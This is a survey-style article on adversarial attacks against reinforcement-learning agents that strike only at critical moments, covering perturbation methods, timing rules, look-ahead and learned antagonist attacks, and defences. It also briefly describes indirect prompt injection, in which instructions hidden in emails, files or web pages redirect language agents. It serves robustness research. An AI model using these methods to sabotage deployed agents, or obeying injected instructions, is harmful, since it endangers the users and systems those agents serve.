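# Adversarial attacks timed to an agent's most consequential decisions, and defences against them

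## Why the timing of an attack matters

An adversarial attack on an AI agent is deliberate interference that leads the agent to act badly. An adversary might alter the image that a game-playing program receives, move in front of a robot to throw it off balance, or plant a false statement in a document that an AI office assistant will read. In a timed attack, the adversary interferes only at selected moments, usually the few when a wrong decision would do the most harm. Such an attack can do nearly as much damage as constant interference, and it gives anyone watching the agent fewer chances to notice. Much of the research builds on 2017 work on Atari video games. Researchers have since applied the idea to simulated robots, driving, team games and language models that use software tools.

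### The agent and its decisions

Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the environment is in some *state*. The agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of that state, and its *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*. The action moves the environment to a new state and earns a *reward*, a number that may be negative. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Many methods also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

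Immediate reward is a poor guide to a good action, since a move that earns nothing may lead to a win or a loss fifty steps later. The *action value* Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Some agents learn a network that estimates Q for every available action and take the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the best-known method of this kind and a frequent target in early work on attacks.

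### The every-step attack

An *adversarial example* is an input with a tiny, carefully computed change that can sharply alter a neural network's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that these inputs, already known from image classifiers, also work on trained agents. The adversary changes the image the policy receives but not the game itself.

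They computed the change with the fast gradient sign method. This method takes the action the policy currently ranks highest, finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel would reduce the weight the policy puts on that action, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. The change is ε · sign(∇J), where J measures how far the policy's output is from putting all its weight on its top action, and ∇J is the slope of J with respect to each pixel.

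Huang and colleagues tested small adversarial changes to the input image on agents playing four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They trained the agents with three methods and averaged each result over ten episodes. Changing pixel brightness by only 0.001 (ε) on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases, and DQN agents' scores fell more than the others'. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, too small to see on a screen. Rounding to 8 bits would erase it, so the adversary must be able to alter the pixel values after the image has been digitised.

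The adversary in these experiments attacked at every time step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) named this the "uniform attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and considered it crude. It treats each frame as a separate problem, although every action affects later frames. Constant tampering is also easier to detect, and rewards are rare in many games, so most of the effort is wasted. Their timed attack did as much damage across five Atari games while attacking, on average, at a quarter of the time steps.

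### The timed attack as an optimisation problem

Lin and colleagues wrote the adversary's task down formally. Take an episode of L time steps with observations s_1, …, s_L. For each step t the adversary sets a switch b_t, equal to 1 if it attacks and 0 if it does not, and picks a perturbation δ_t, the change it would make to the observation. The agent then receives s_t + b_t δ_t. With R for the expected return over the episode, the problem is:

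minimise R(s_1 + b_1 δ_1, …, s_L + b_L δ_L)

subject to b_t = 0 or 1 for every t, and b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L ≤ Γ

The *attack budget* Γ is the largest number of steps the adversary may attack, and it is much smaller than L. A separate limit, the *perturbation size*, keeps each δ_t small. Setting Γ equal to L gives the every-step attack.

An adversary that chooses whether to attack at each of L steps has 2^L possible schedules, or about 10^30 for 100 steps. Limiting it to at most five attacks still leaves about 79 million. The adversary cannot score each step separately and pick the best ones, because an attack at step 20 changes the action there, which changes the state at step 21 and everything afterwards. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes the same difficulty for an adversary that tampers with actions and greedily minimises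 reward at each step. These minimisation problems are not independent, because the action at one step affects later states.

The problem is sometimes easier than the exponential count suggests. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary attacking an agent with a fixed policy faces an ordinary sequential decision problem, in which its actions are the available manipulations and its reward can be the agent's loss. Standard planning methods solve this problem in time polynomial in the size of the environment. Defending is harder, because when the adversary can tamper with observations, finding the best defence is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method handles all large cases efficiently.

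A limit on the number of strikes fits into the same scheme if the state includes the number remaining, as in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023). In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) studied a decision maker whose environment may depart from its normal behaviour at most D times. They work backwards from the last time step. For every state and every number d of departures still available, they compare what the decision maker would collect if the adversary struck now and had d − 1 departures left with what the decision maker would collect if the adversary held back and kept all d. The adversary strikes when striking gives the lower total, which means that the strike does more damage now than it could if saved for later.

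In that model the decision maker notices each deviation and can count how many remain, so it knows when no more can occur. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this a significant departure from the usual set-up, in which an agent sees the states it passes through but cannot directly tell whether someone has altered the transition probabilities. If both sides must instead fix their plans in advance, the decision maker's problem becomes NP-hard as well.

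Exact methods help little against a video game, where the input is a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images and there are too many possible states to enumerate. Lin and colleagues instead used a rule of thumb and split the problem into *when to attack*, which is the choice of the switches b_t, and *how to attack*, which is the choice of δ_t at a step already selected. For the second part, they looked for a perturbation that would move the agent from its most preferred action to its least preferred one. The split is a simplification, since the best perturbation at one step can depend on those before it. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, take the preceding perturbations into account when generating each new one, and report a gain of about 3% over an earlier attack that also plans for future reward.

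### Value spread and critical states

To decide when to attack, the adversary needs a measure of how much each decision matters. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had already used one for a friendlier purpose. Their trained program could advise a learner only a fixed number of times, and they wanted it to save its advice for the moments that counted. They scored each state by its *value spread*, a measure they credit to earlier work by Clouse:

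I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a), over all actions a

If every action leads to the same future reward, the spread in reward between actions is zero, and an attack does not reduce the agent's reward even if it completely fools the agent. In the game Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor found that the spread peaked periodically during an episode, because some moves could lose the game while many others were trivial.

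A *critical state* is one in which a wrong action causes a large loss. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicle is nearby, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little, but if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once.

Researchers use different formulas to pick out these states. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues subtract the average action value from the best one and call the state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, tie criticality to the variance of the action values. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, also use the variance, and treat the top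 10% of states as critical. In a maze with a single safe gap between two cliffs, their variance score was highest in the gap.

The difference between a state's best and average action values can greatly understate the harm an attack could do there. If nine of a state's ten actions are worth 10 points and one is worth 0, an agent acting at random would lose 1 point on average, which is the best-minus-average figure. An adversary that can steer the agent to any action would choose the bad one, and the agent would lose all 10 points. That loss equals the value spread, the difference between the best and worst action values. The spread is still an imperfect guide to timing. Action values describe what happens if the agent follows its policy undisturbed afterwards, so they leave out the harm further attacks could do, and in practice the adversary has only a network's estimate of them.

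### A worked example

A hypothetical episode of 100 time steps illustrates how much timing can matter. A wrong action loses the agent 0.1 points at each of 95 steps and 10 points at each of the other five.

| Attack | Steps attacked | Points lost | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100 | 59.5 | 100% |
| Five random steps | 5 | about 3 on average | 5% |
| The five critical steps | 5 | 50 | 84% |

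Random timing usually does less damage than its average. In about 77% of draws, the five steps include no critical one, and the agent loses only half a point. An adversary that hits all five critical steps does 84% of the maximum damage by attacking a twentieth of the steps, and a sixth attack would add only 0.1 points. Timing matters this much because the losses are concentrated in a few steps. If each of the 100 errors lost the agent the same 0.595 points, attacking any five steps would do the same damage.

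The arithmetic assumes that damages add up and that every attack succeeds, but either assumption can be false. If a critical error ends the episode, as a crash does, the adversary can cause only one of the large losses, so one attack does as much damage as five. An agent may also be harder to fool when it prefers one action by a wide margin. If attacks worked half the time at critical steps and always elsewhere, the agent would lose 34.5 points on average to the every-step attack and 25, or 72% as many, to the five-step attack. The example also assumes that the adversary knows which steps are critical, whereas a real adversary has to work this out.

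In some tasks, an attacker gains nothing by waiting for a particular moment. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an adversary learned when to jam an automatic controller. On two simple balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, it began jamming at the first time step of every episode. Compared at the 95% level, it needed 34 and 35 steps of jamming to cause a crash, against 30 for an adversary that simply jammed from the start. Presumably a pole that needs constant correction is about as vulnerable at one moment as at the next. On a simulated drone, the learned adversary needed 31 steps against more than 80, but it also usually began almost at once. Its advantage came from the pattern of jamming over many steps.

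### Three ways to reach the agent

How well an adversary can choose its moment depends on how it reaches the agent and what it can learn from there.

The most direct way to attack an agent is to alter its observations. This is demanding, because the adversary needs access to the input and must know enough to compute a harmful change. In the *white-box* setting, it has the policy's network weights and can calculate how strongly the agent prefers each action at the current step. In the *black-box* setting, it lacks the weights but can train a substitute agent on the same task and compute perturbations against that. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one policy often worked on another, but were less effective when the adversary knew less about its target. Work by He and colleagues in 2026 still uses the same two settings. To time its attacks, the adversary must also follow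 the episode as it happens and decide whether to attack before the agent acts.

Outside the laboratory, an adversary can rarely edit what an agent perceives. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in the street, and cannot make a building disappear. The adversary in the paper is another player in the same game and attacks through its moves. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, but it must play the agent repeatedly while the agent's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it. With the agent's policy fixed, the game becomes a one-player task that the adversary can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training took 20 million time steps,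 less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. The adversary never computes when to attack, and learns any timing it has through this training.

Language agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) can also be attacked through the text they read. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the adversary hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent opens while working. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the adversary only needs to be able to place content where the agent will come across it, without access to the conversation between user and agent.

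Researchers differ on what else to assume about the adversary. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes the adversary knows the system's full design, including its tools and prompt templates, as well as the weights if they are public. In one variant, the adversary does not know the user's task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, assume a much less informed adversary, an ordinary participant such as a vendor or the buyer in a refund dispute. This adversary knows roughly which decisions its documents will inform, but cannot see the agent's reasoning, other people's private records or the exact request.

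An adversary in that position plants its text before the run begins, so it cannot wait for a critical state before attacking and has to guess which decision the agent will be making when it reads the text. Zhang and colleagues accept that the adversary cannot ensure that a given run reaches that decision, so they pair each attack with a task that leads to it. Their success rates therefore measure how often the attack works once the agent has reached the decision. A real adversary would also have to consider how often the agent reaches it.

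## Atari games: attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

In Pong, an agent moves a paddle to return a ball. For much of a rally the ball is on the far side of the screen, and a wrong move does no harm because the agent has time to correct it. Lin and colleagues based their timed attack on this observation. They assumed that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action over another only when the choice matters. An adversary that can see the agent's preferences would then know when to attack.

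### Measuring preference

Lin and colleagues attacked two kinds of agent, and the measure of preference differs slightly between them. A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, trains a policy network that outputs a probability for each action. For A3C agents, the *preference function* is the gap between the highest and the lowest of these probabilities:

c(s) = highest π(s, a) − lowest π(s, a), over all actions a

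Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent gives each of three actions a probability of one third, c is 0. If it gives one action 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, c is 0.97. The adversary chooses a threshold β and attacks at every step where c(s) is at least β. Raising β makes attacks rarer, so the threshold takes the place of the attack budget Γ. But β doesn't fix the number of attacks in advance, and the adversary will attack more often in episodes where the agent strongly prefers one action at many steps.

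DQN agents output action values instead of probabilities. Lin and colleagues convert the values with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

p(s, a) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and c(s) is again the highest share minus the lowest. Raising the temperature T evens out the shares, which go almost entirely to the action with the largest value when T is low. Lin and colleagues used T = 1.

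According to Schott and colleagues, applying the rule takes only one forward pass through the network, the same computation the agent performs to choose an action. The adversary does not need a model of the game or have to simulate what happens next.

In one Pong episode, Lin and colleagues perturbed the image at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle and c was below the threshold, and the score did not change. At step 84, when the ball was close and the agent strongly preferred to move up, a small perturbation made it move down instead and miss the ball.

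To push the agent to its least preferred action, the attack used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a small change to the input that makes a network produce a particular wrong output. The search stopped once no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.007, which is less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

### The experiment on five games

Lin and colleagues trained A3C and DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They attacked each agent using a range of thresholds and recorded its score and the share of time steps attacked. Their figure of a quarter of the time steps is an average of the lowest attack rates that reduced the score as much as attacking at every step did.

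Lin and colleagues found that DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in "most games except Pong". Since A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN, they suggested that stronger agents may also be more robust, but a comparison of two training methods is weak evidence for a general rule.

The 25% figure is the best result found by trying many thresholds. An adversary would have to find a good threshold before the real attack, presumably by practising on a copy of the game. Altering 25% of the images is also still a lot of tampering, amounting to 250 images in an episode of 1,000 steps. Later methods did similar damage to Atari agents in one to three steps, according to *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

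### How much of the damage comes from timing

The timed attack matched the every-step attack with a quarter of the strikes, but attacking any quarter of the steps might have worked as well. Testing whether the preference rule picks good moments requires comparing the timed attack with one that strikes equally often but ignores the state of the game.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) makes a similar comparison with a different timing rule, using an A3C agent that plays Pong. Besides a policy, A3C trains a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from its current state. In the timed attack, Kos and Song perturbed the image only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 images per episode and did great damage. Perturbing every tenth image, or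 about 125 per episode, did much less. Because the two attacks perturbed nearly the same number of images, the difference in damage must come mostly from timing.

Computing a new perturbation every tenth image and reusing it on the images in between worked as well as computing a new one for every image. The adversary does less computation this way but still alters every image the agent sees.

The value function is a rough guide to how much the agent's next action matters. A high value means that the agent expects to do well, which may be true whatever it does next. For example, the value is high when the agent has just hit a shot that the opponent cannot reach, although no action can then change the outcome. When the agent is about to concede a point, the value may be low even though the next move decides the rally. The preference function at least compares the agent's possible actions.

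Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the preference rule with random timing. Instead of Atari games, they used three simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for a target, a vehicle collecting bananas, and a small self-driving car. Their interference was cruder and modelled on sensor jamming. The adversary blanked out the sensor readings, blurred them with Gaussian noise, or added a gradient-based perturbation of size 0.3, more than forty times the limit in the Atari experiments. The table gives the average reward of their DQN agents over the three kinds of noise.

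| Task | No attack | Random timing | Preference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| Banana collector | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Self-driving car | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The preference rule did far more damage than random timing in all three. The two were not limited in the same way, because Yang and colleagues capped the random jammer at 40 strikes per episode but used a threshold of 0.3 for the preference rule. Their improved version of the rule, which keeps a running weight for each action, cut the robot arm's reward to 4.2 and the car's to 0.2. A third adversary had no access to the agent's network and learned when to strike by trial and error. It did about as well as the original rule, which suggests that an adversary can find good moments to attack without reading the agent's preferences.

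The evidence from Atari is more mixed. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) compared the preference rule with attacks spread uniformly over the episode. Their score combined the reward lost, the share of perturbations that changed the agent's action, and how rarely the adversary attacked. With all three methods of computing perturbations, the preference rule scored higher in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing but lower in Fishing Derby and even in Ms. Pac-Man, one of the original five games. Because the score combines damage with rarity, a lower score does not necessarily mean less damage.

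In 2026, He and colleagues tested the preference rule again, alongside an attack that used the fast gradient sign method at every step. The table shows the white-box results for undefended DQN agents in four of the original games. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Game | No attack | Timed attack | Every-step attack | Timed damage as a share of every-step damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
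| Pong | 19.8 | −17.9 | −20.3 | 94% |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 150 | 17 | 94% |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 543 | 165 | 98% |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 1,181 | 401 | 75% |

The timed attack ruined the agents' play in every game but never quite matched the every-step attack. Against an A3C agent in Pong, it did 77% as much damage. According to He and colleagues, the timed attack fell short because critical states are hard to locate. A different threshold might have narrowed the gap, since Lin and colleagues had lowered theirs until their timed attack did as much damage as attacking at every step.

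### When preference is a poor guide to the stakes

The preference rule assumes that an agent strongly prefers one action when the most is at stake, but this assumption can easily fail. In a hypothetical decision with three actions valued at 5, 0 and 0, a wrong action loses 5 points. In another, with actions valued at 10, 9.9 and −20, the agent has little reason to prefer the first action to the second, yet an adversary that can steer it to the third takes away 30 points.

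| Action values | Value spread | c at T = 1 | c at T = 10 | Variance of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 8.3 |
| 10, 9.9, −20 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 299 |

With a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.6, the adversary would attack where 5 points are at stake but not where 30 are. In the 30-point state, the two good actions have probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, and the disastrous one has almost none. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, c, is therefore only about 0.52, and it would stay there even if the worst action were worth −2,000. In general, if several actions are equally good and the rest are terrible, c is about 1 divided by the number of good actions. For example, c would be about 0.5 for a car that could avoid a collision equally well by braking or by changing lanes.

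Pong has a mild form of the problem. Kos and Song checked the game's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and no movement. If two actions both move the paddle up and a DQN agent values them equally, neither can get more than half the probability, so c cannot exceed 0.5 however urgent the move. A low enough threshold can still trigger an attack at these moments. Lin and colleagues tried many thresholds, so they could adjust the attack to such quirks in each game.

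At T = 10, the ranking in the table reverses, and the 30-point decision gets the higher score. As the temperature rises further, c approaches the value spread divided by nT, where n is the number of actions, so at very high temperatures c ranks states by their value spread. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. A threshold that works in one game may therefore be useless in another with a different point scale.

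An adversary attacking a DQN agent could avoid these problems by using the spread of the agent's action values directly. An A3C agent estimates the value of a state but not of each action, so the adversary has to rely on the action probabilities. These can also mislead in the opposite direction. Training raises the probability of the better action even if it is only slightly better, so an A3C agent can strongly prefer one action when the choice makes almost no difference.

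Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the variance of the raw action values instead, which correctly ranks the two decisions above. They applied it to a slightly different problem, in which the adversary watched the first part of an episode, computed a single perturbation from the 20% of images with the highest variance, and added it to every later image. They also offered a proof that attacking a high-variance state reduces the agent's reward more than attacking a low-variance one. The proof assumes that the state with the higher variance also has the wider range of values, which is not always true. If nine of ten actions are worth 10 and the other is worth 0, the range is 10 and the variance is 10. If five are worth 8 and five are worth 0, the range falls to 8 but the variance rises to about 18.

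Li and colleagues point out that some adversaries instead attack when the variance is low, because they care more about staying hidden than about doing immediate damage.

### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also proposed the *enchanting attack*, in which the adversary tries to bring the agent to a particular state within H steps, such as a collision with a certain obstacle, rather than simply lower its score.

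The adversary first needs to know which actions would lead there. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction model, a network that takes recent images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the image that would result. The planning then works as follows:

1. The adversary samples 2,000 random action sequences of length H and uses the model to predict where each would lead.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences whose predicted final image is closest to the target, and samples new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds of this it settles on the best one.
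3. It computes a perturbation that makes the agent take the first action in the plan.
4. The game moves on one step, and the adversary plans again from the new state.

The adversary plans again at each step, so it can recover if the agent does not take the intended action. The prediction model is trained only on video of the game, without information about the agent, but the adversary needs such information to compute the perturbations.

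To choose targets without bias, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten points in an episode, played random actions for H steps and took the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that target. They tested values of H from 1 to 120 and counted an attack as successful when the final image was close enough to the target image, pixel by pixel. In Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the video model's predictions were less accurate.

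This test shows that an adversary can control where an agent goes over a short distance. It is weaker evidence that an adversary can lead the agent into disaster, because every target was a state that random play had just reached from the same starting point, and few of these would have been especially dangerous. Comparing whole images is also a loose standard in a game like Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels. The enchanting attack perturbs the image at every step, so reaching a target 40 steps away takes about 40 perturbations in a row, whereas the preference rule would leave many of those steps unperturbed.

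### Undefended agents

All the damage reported so far was to undefended agents, and the original results are now dated. In 2017, Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier work on defending deep reinforcement learning agents against such attacks. In an early attempt the same year, Kos and Song continued training their Pong agent on perturbed images, and it then resisted perturbations both larger and smaller than those it had trained on. They called the result preliminary and warned that the agent might still be vulnerable to other attack methods.

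He and colleagues found that the 2017 attack has little effect on defended agents. A DQN agent trained on adversarial examples averaged 17.9 points in Pong without interference and 15.1 under the timed attack, and a similarly trained A3C agent lost almost no points. Even a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, kept an otherwise vulnerable DQN agent at 17.4 points.

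The timed attack failed because its perturbations seldom changed the agent's actions in a way that mattered, not because of its timing. The fast gradient sign method, applied at every step against the same adversarially trained DQN agent, failed for the same reason and left the score at 16.1. The attack that He and colleagues designed, which computes its perturbations differently, lowered that agent's score to −10.2.

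They also measured how easily a detector could spot the altered images, which bears on the claim that timed attacks are harder to notice. One detector flagged 69% of the Pong images altered by the timed attack and 83% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method. If each detection were independent, an adversary using the timed attack would have about a 3% chance of getting three altered images past the detector. Attacking a quarter of the steps would therefore offer almost no concealment from such a detector, unless false alarms were so common that the operator ignored them.

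## Pong, racing and robot control: finding the fewest steps to attack

The preference rule is based only on the current step. An adversary that wants to succeed with one or two strikes also needs to know roughly what each strike will lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks to address this in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the *critical point attack*, the adversary predicts the next few steps and compares the results of every possible strike. In the *antagonist attack*, it trains a second agent to decide when to strike and which wrong action to induce. Both attacks alter the victim's observations, using Carlini and Wagner's method to compute the changes, as Lin and colleagues did.

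### Predicting the damage

For the critical point attack, the adversary first trains a *prediction model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames recorded while the victim was learning. In the Atari games, the model predicts the contents of the game's memory instead of the screen image, because positions such as the ball's are hard to read off an image.

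The adversary also needs a *divergence function* T, which turns a state into a number that measures how much danger the agent is in. It then chooses how many strikes to make in a row (N), how many steps ahead to look (M, which is at least N) and a damage threshold Δ. At each time step t, it does the following:

1. It predicts the state M steps ahead if it leaves the agent alone, s_{t+M}, and computes T for that state.
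2. It lists every sequence of N actions that it could make the agent take.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the state M steps ahead, s'_{t+M}, assuming that the agent takes the induced actions first and then follows its own policy again.
4. It computes the damage, |T(s'_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})|.
5. If the damage exceeds Δ, it perturbs the next N observations to induce that sequence. Otherwise it waits one step and starts again.

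To predict the agent's own responses, the adversary must be able to run a copy of its policy.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the agent steers. T is the car's distance from the centre of the road, measured from 0 at the centre line to 1 at the edge. They set N to 1, because one wrong turn of the wheel was enough to cause a crash, and M to 3, because a wrong turn usually takes a few steps to have an effect. At each step the adversary tries 200 steering angles in the prediction model. At step 36, none would take the car far off course, so the adversary waits. At step 64, one angle would put the car in serious danger by step 67, so the adversary strikes. For example, if the model predicted a distance of 0.1 without the strike and 1.0 with it, the damage would be 0.9.

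To check these predictions, Sun and colleagues carried out the same strikes in the simulator and found that the attack had identified the critical moments correctly 81.5% of the time. They then ran 2,000 episodes with different thresholds, and about 0.82 worked best. With a low threshold, the adversary accepts a strike that does little harm, and with a high one it may never strike.

The threshold also limits how well the adversary can time its attack. The adversary attacks at the first moment bad enough to meet the threshold, without knowing whether a worse one will come later. Mannor and colleagues' method does compare attacking now with attacking later, but it requires a complete model of a small environment.

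### The price of looking ahead

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of strikes, N. If the agent has k possible actions, there are k^N sequences, and each takes M predictions to evaluate. With 200 possible actions and M = 3, a single strike on the racing car takes 600 predictions at every step while the adversary waits. Two strikes in a row would mean 40,000 sequences, and five would mean 320 billion. Pong has six actions, so a two-strike attack involves only 36 sequences. Sun and colleagues describe trying every combination as the simplest option and allow other planning methods. For instance, the adversary could sample promising sequences, as in the enchanting attack, but it might miss the best one.

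The problem is worse for robots because they have several motors. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has three. With 200 settings for each motor, even a single strike would have 8 million possible actions.

Another difficulty is that someone has to write T by hand for each task. For Pong and Breakout (a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks), Sun and colleagues multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was heading for the player's edge of the screen. This takes some understanding of the game, since the distance only matters when the ball is approaching. They also tried using the agent's reward as T, which requires no such knowledge, but the model's reward predictions became inaccurate further into the future. The threshold also depends on the task. Values between 9 and 56 worked in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout,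 compared with less than 1 in the racing game.

### Corners and straights

The preference rule doesn't work on the original racing agent, because that agent outputs one steering angle from a continuous range and so has no action probabilities to compare. To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent that chose among seven fixed angles. The critical point attack needed one strike against this agent, while the preference rule needed about 80 strikes, or 20% of a 400-step episode, to do the same damage.

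The timing of the strikes helps explain this difference. On one stretch of track, the critical point attack tended to strike between steps 105 and 135, when the car was near a corner and unstable. The preference rule tended to strike between steps 65 and 95, when the car was on a straight. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is highest when the car drives fast along the middle of the road. The agent strongly preferred to keep going straight there, although a brief steering error would do little harm. A3C agents can therefore have strong preferences at unimportant moments in practice as well as in theory.

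Timing may not account for the whole difference, because the two attacks also choose different actions. The preference rule pushes the agent towards its least preferred action, while the critical point attack picks the action with the worst predicted result. Testing an attack that strikes at the corner but induces the least preferred angle would show how much the timing and the choice of action each contribute.

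### A second agent that learns when to strike

In the antagonist attack, the adversary trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, whose reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward. This requires no prediction model or divergence function. The antagonist observes the current state and outputs a number p and an action a′. If p is above 0.5 and the antagonist has strikes left, the adversary perturbs the observation so that the victim takes a′. Otherwise the victim acts normally. Over many episodes, the antagonist learns when to strike and which action to induce to reduce the victim's reward the most.

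The adversary still needs the victim's network to compute the perturbations, and it must be able to practise against the victim. Sun and colleagues trained the antagonists for 8 million frames on each of four robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They allowed one to five strikes per episode and looked for the fewest that greatly reduced the victim's reward. The table compares their step counts.

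| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack | Preference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS racing | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | – | 1 | does not apply |
| Inverted Pendulum (pole on a cart) | – | 2 | does not apply |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | – | 3 | does not apply |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | – | 5 | does not apply |

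The abstract gives "fewer than 5 steps" for the robot tasks, but HalfCheetah needed five. The task rules probably explain part of the variation. In the standard versions of Hopper, Inverted Pendulum and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so one well-timed attack can eliminate all the remaining reward. HalfCheetah episodes always run to their full length, which gives the robot time to recover.

In Atari, the antagonist attack needed one more step than the critical point attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the antagonist having to find a good strategy without knowledge of the game.

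These step counts are for undefended agents. Sun and colleagues chose Carlini and Wagner's method because, by their account, it always succeeds in changing a network's output. Attacks often fail against agents trained to resist them, however, and an adversary who can attack only one or two steps then has little chance to try again.

### Six steps or a quarter of the episode

Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that the preference rule needs 25% of the steps in an Atari episode, but in their experiments it needs six steps in Pong and five in Breakout. The figures differ because they measure different things.

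Lin and colleagues reported that attacking an average of 25% of steps lowered the score of a whole game as much as attacking every step. Sun and colleagues apply that figure to "the same applications" as their own attack, but Pong is the only task that both papers tested.

The five and six steps come from Sun and colleagues' experiments, in which the preference rule only had to match the critical point attack. Success there seems to mean making the agent miss one ball. They chose two strikes because a single strike did not stop the paddle from reaching the ball, and they say the antagonist's three strikes fall "in one life cycle". Their reported attack rates also suggest this, since six steps were 9.0% of the total in Pong and five were 4.5% in Breakout, which implies totals of about 67 and 111 steps. A full game of Pong is much longer, at roughly 1,250 images in Kos and Song's experiments.

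If the counts are for one ball, making the agent lose a whole game of Pong 21–0 would take about 42 strikes with the critical point attack and 126 with the preference rule. The second number is about 10% of 1,250, close to the 9.0% that Sun and colleagues report. The critical point attack would then be three times as efficient as the preference rule in Pong and two and a half times as efficient in Breakout. This is an improvement, but a far smaller one than comparing two steps with a quarter of an episode suggests. In racing, by contrast, one strike can ruin the whole run because a crash ends the episode.

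### Learning from very few strikes

An antagonist with a small budget is hard to train. If it may strike five times in an episode of 1,000 steps, at least 995 steps provide no information about which action to induce. After its last strike, its decisions have no effect, but those steps still go into its training data. Its only input is also the current state, which doesn't include the number of strikes it has left. The best decision can depend on that number, since it may be better to wait for a later moment when only one strike remains than when five do.

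Mo, Tang and colleagues addressed the shortage of useful data in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (2023). They split the adversary's policy into one part that decides whether to strike and another that decides which action to induce. Fan, Lei and colleagues report in *Less is More* (2024) that Mo's team also clipped and padded the recorded episodes so that the many steps without a strike would not outweigh the few with one. In their own attack on a simulated car, Fan and colleagues clip each training episode once the adversary has no strikes left. They also tell the adversary how many strikes remain.

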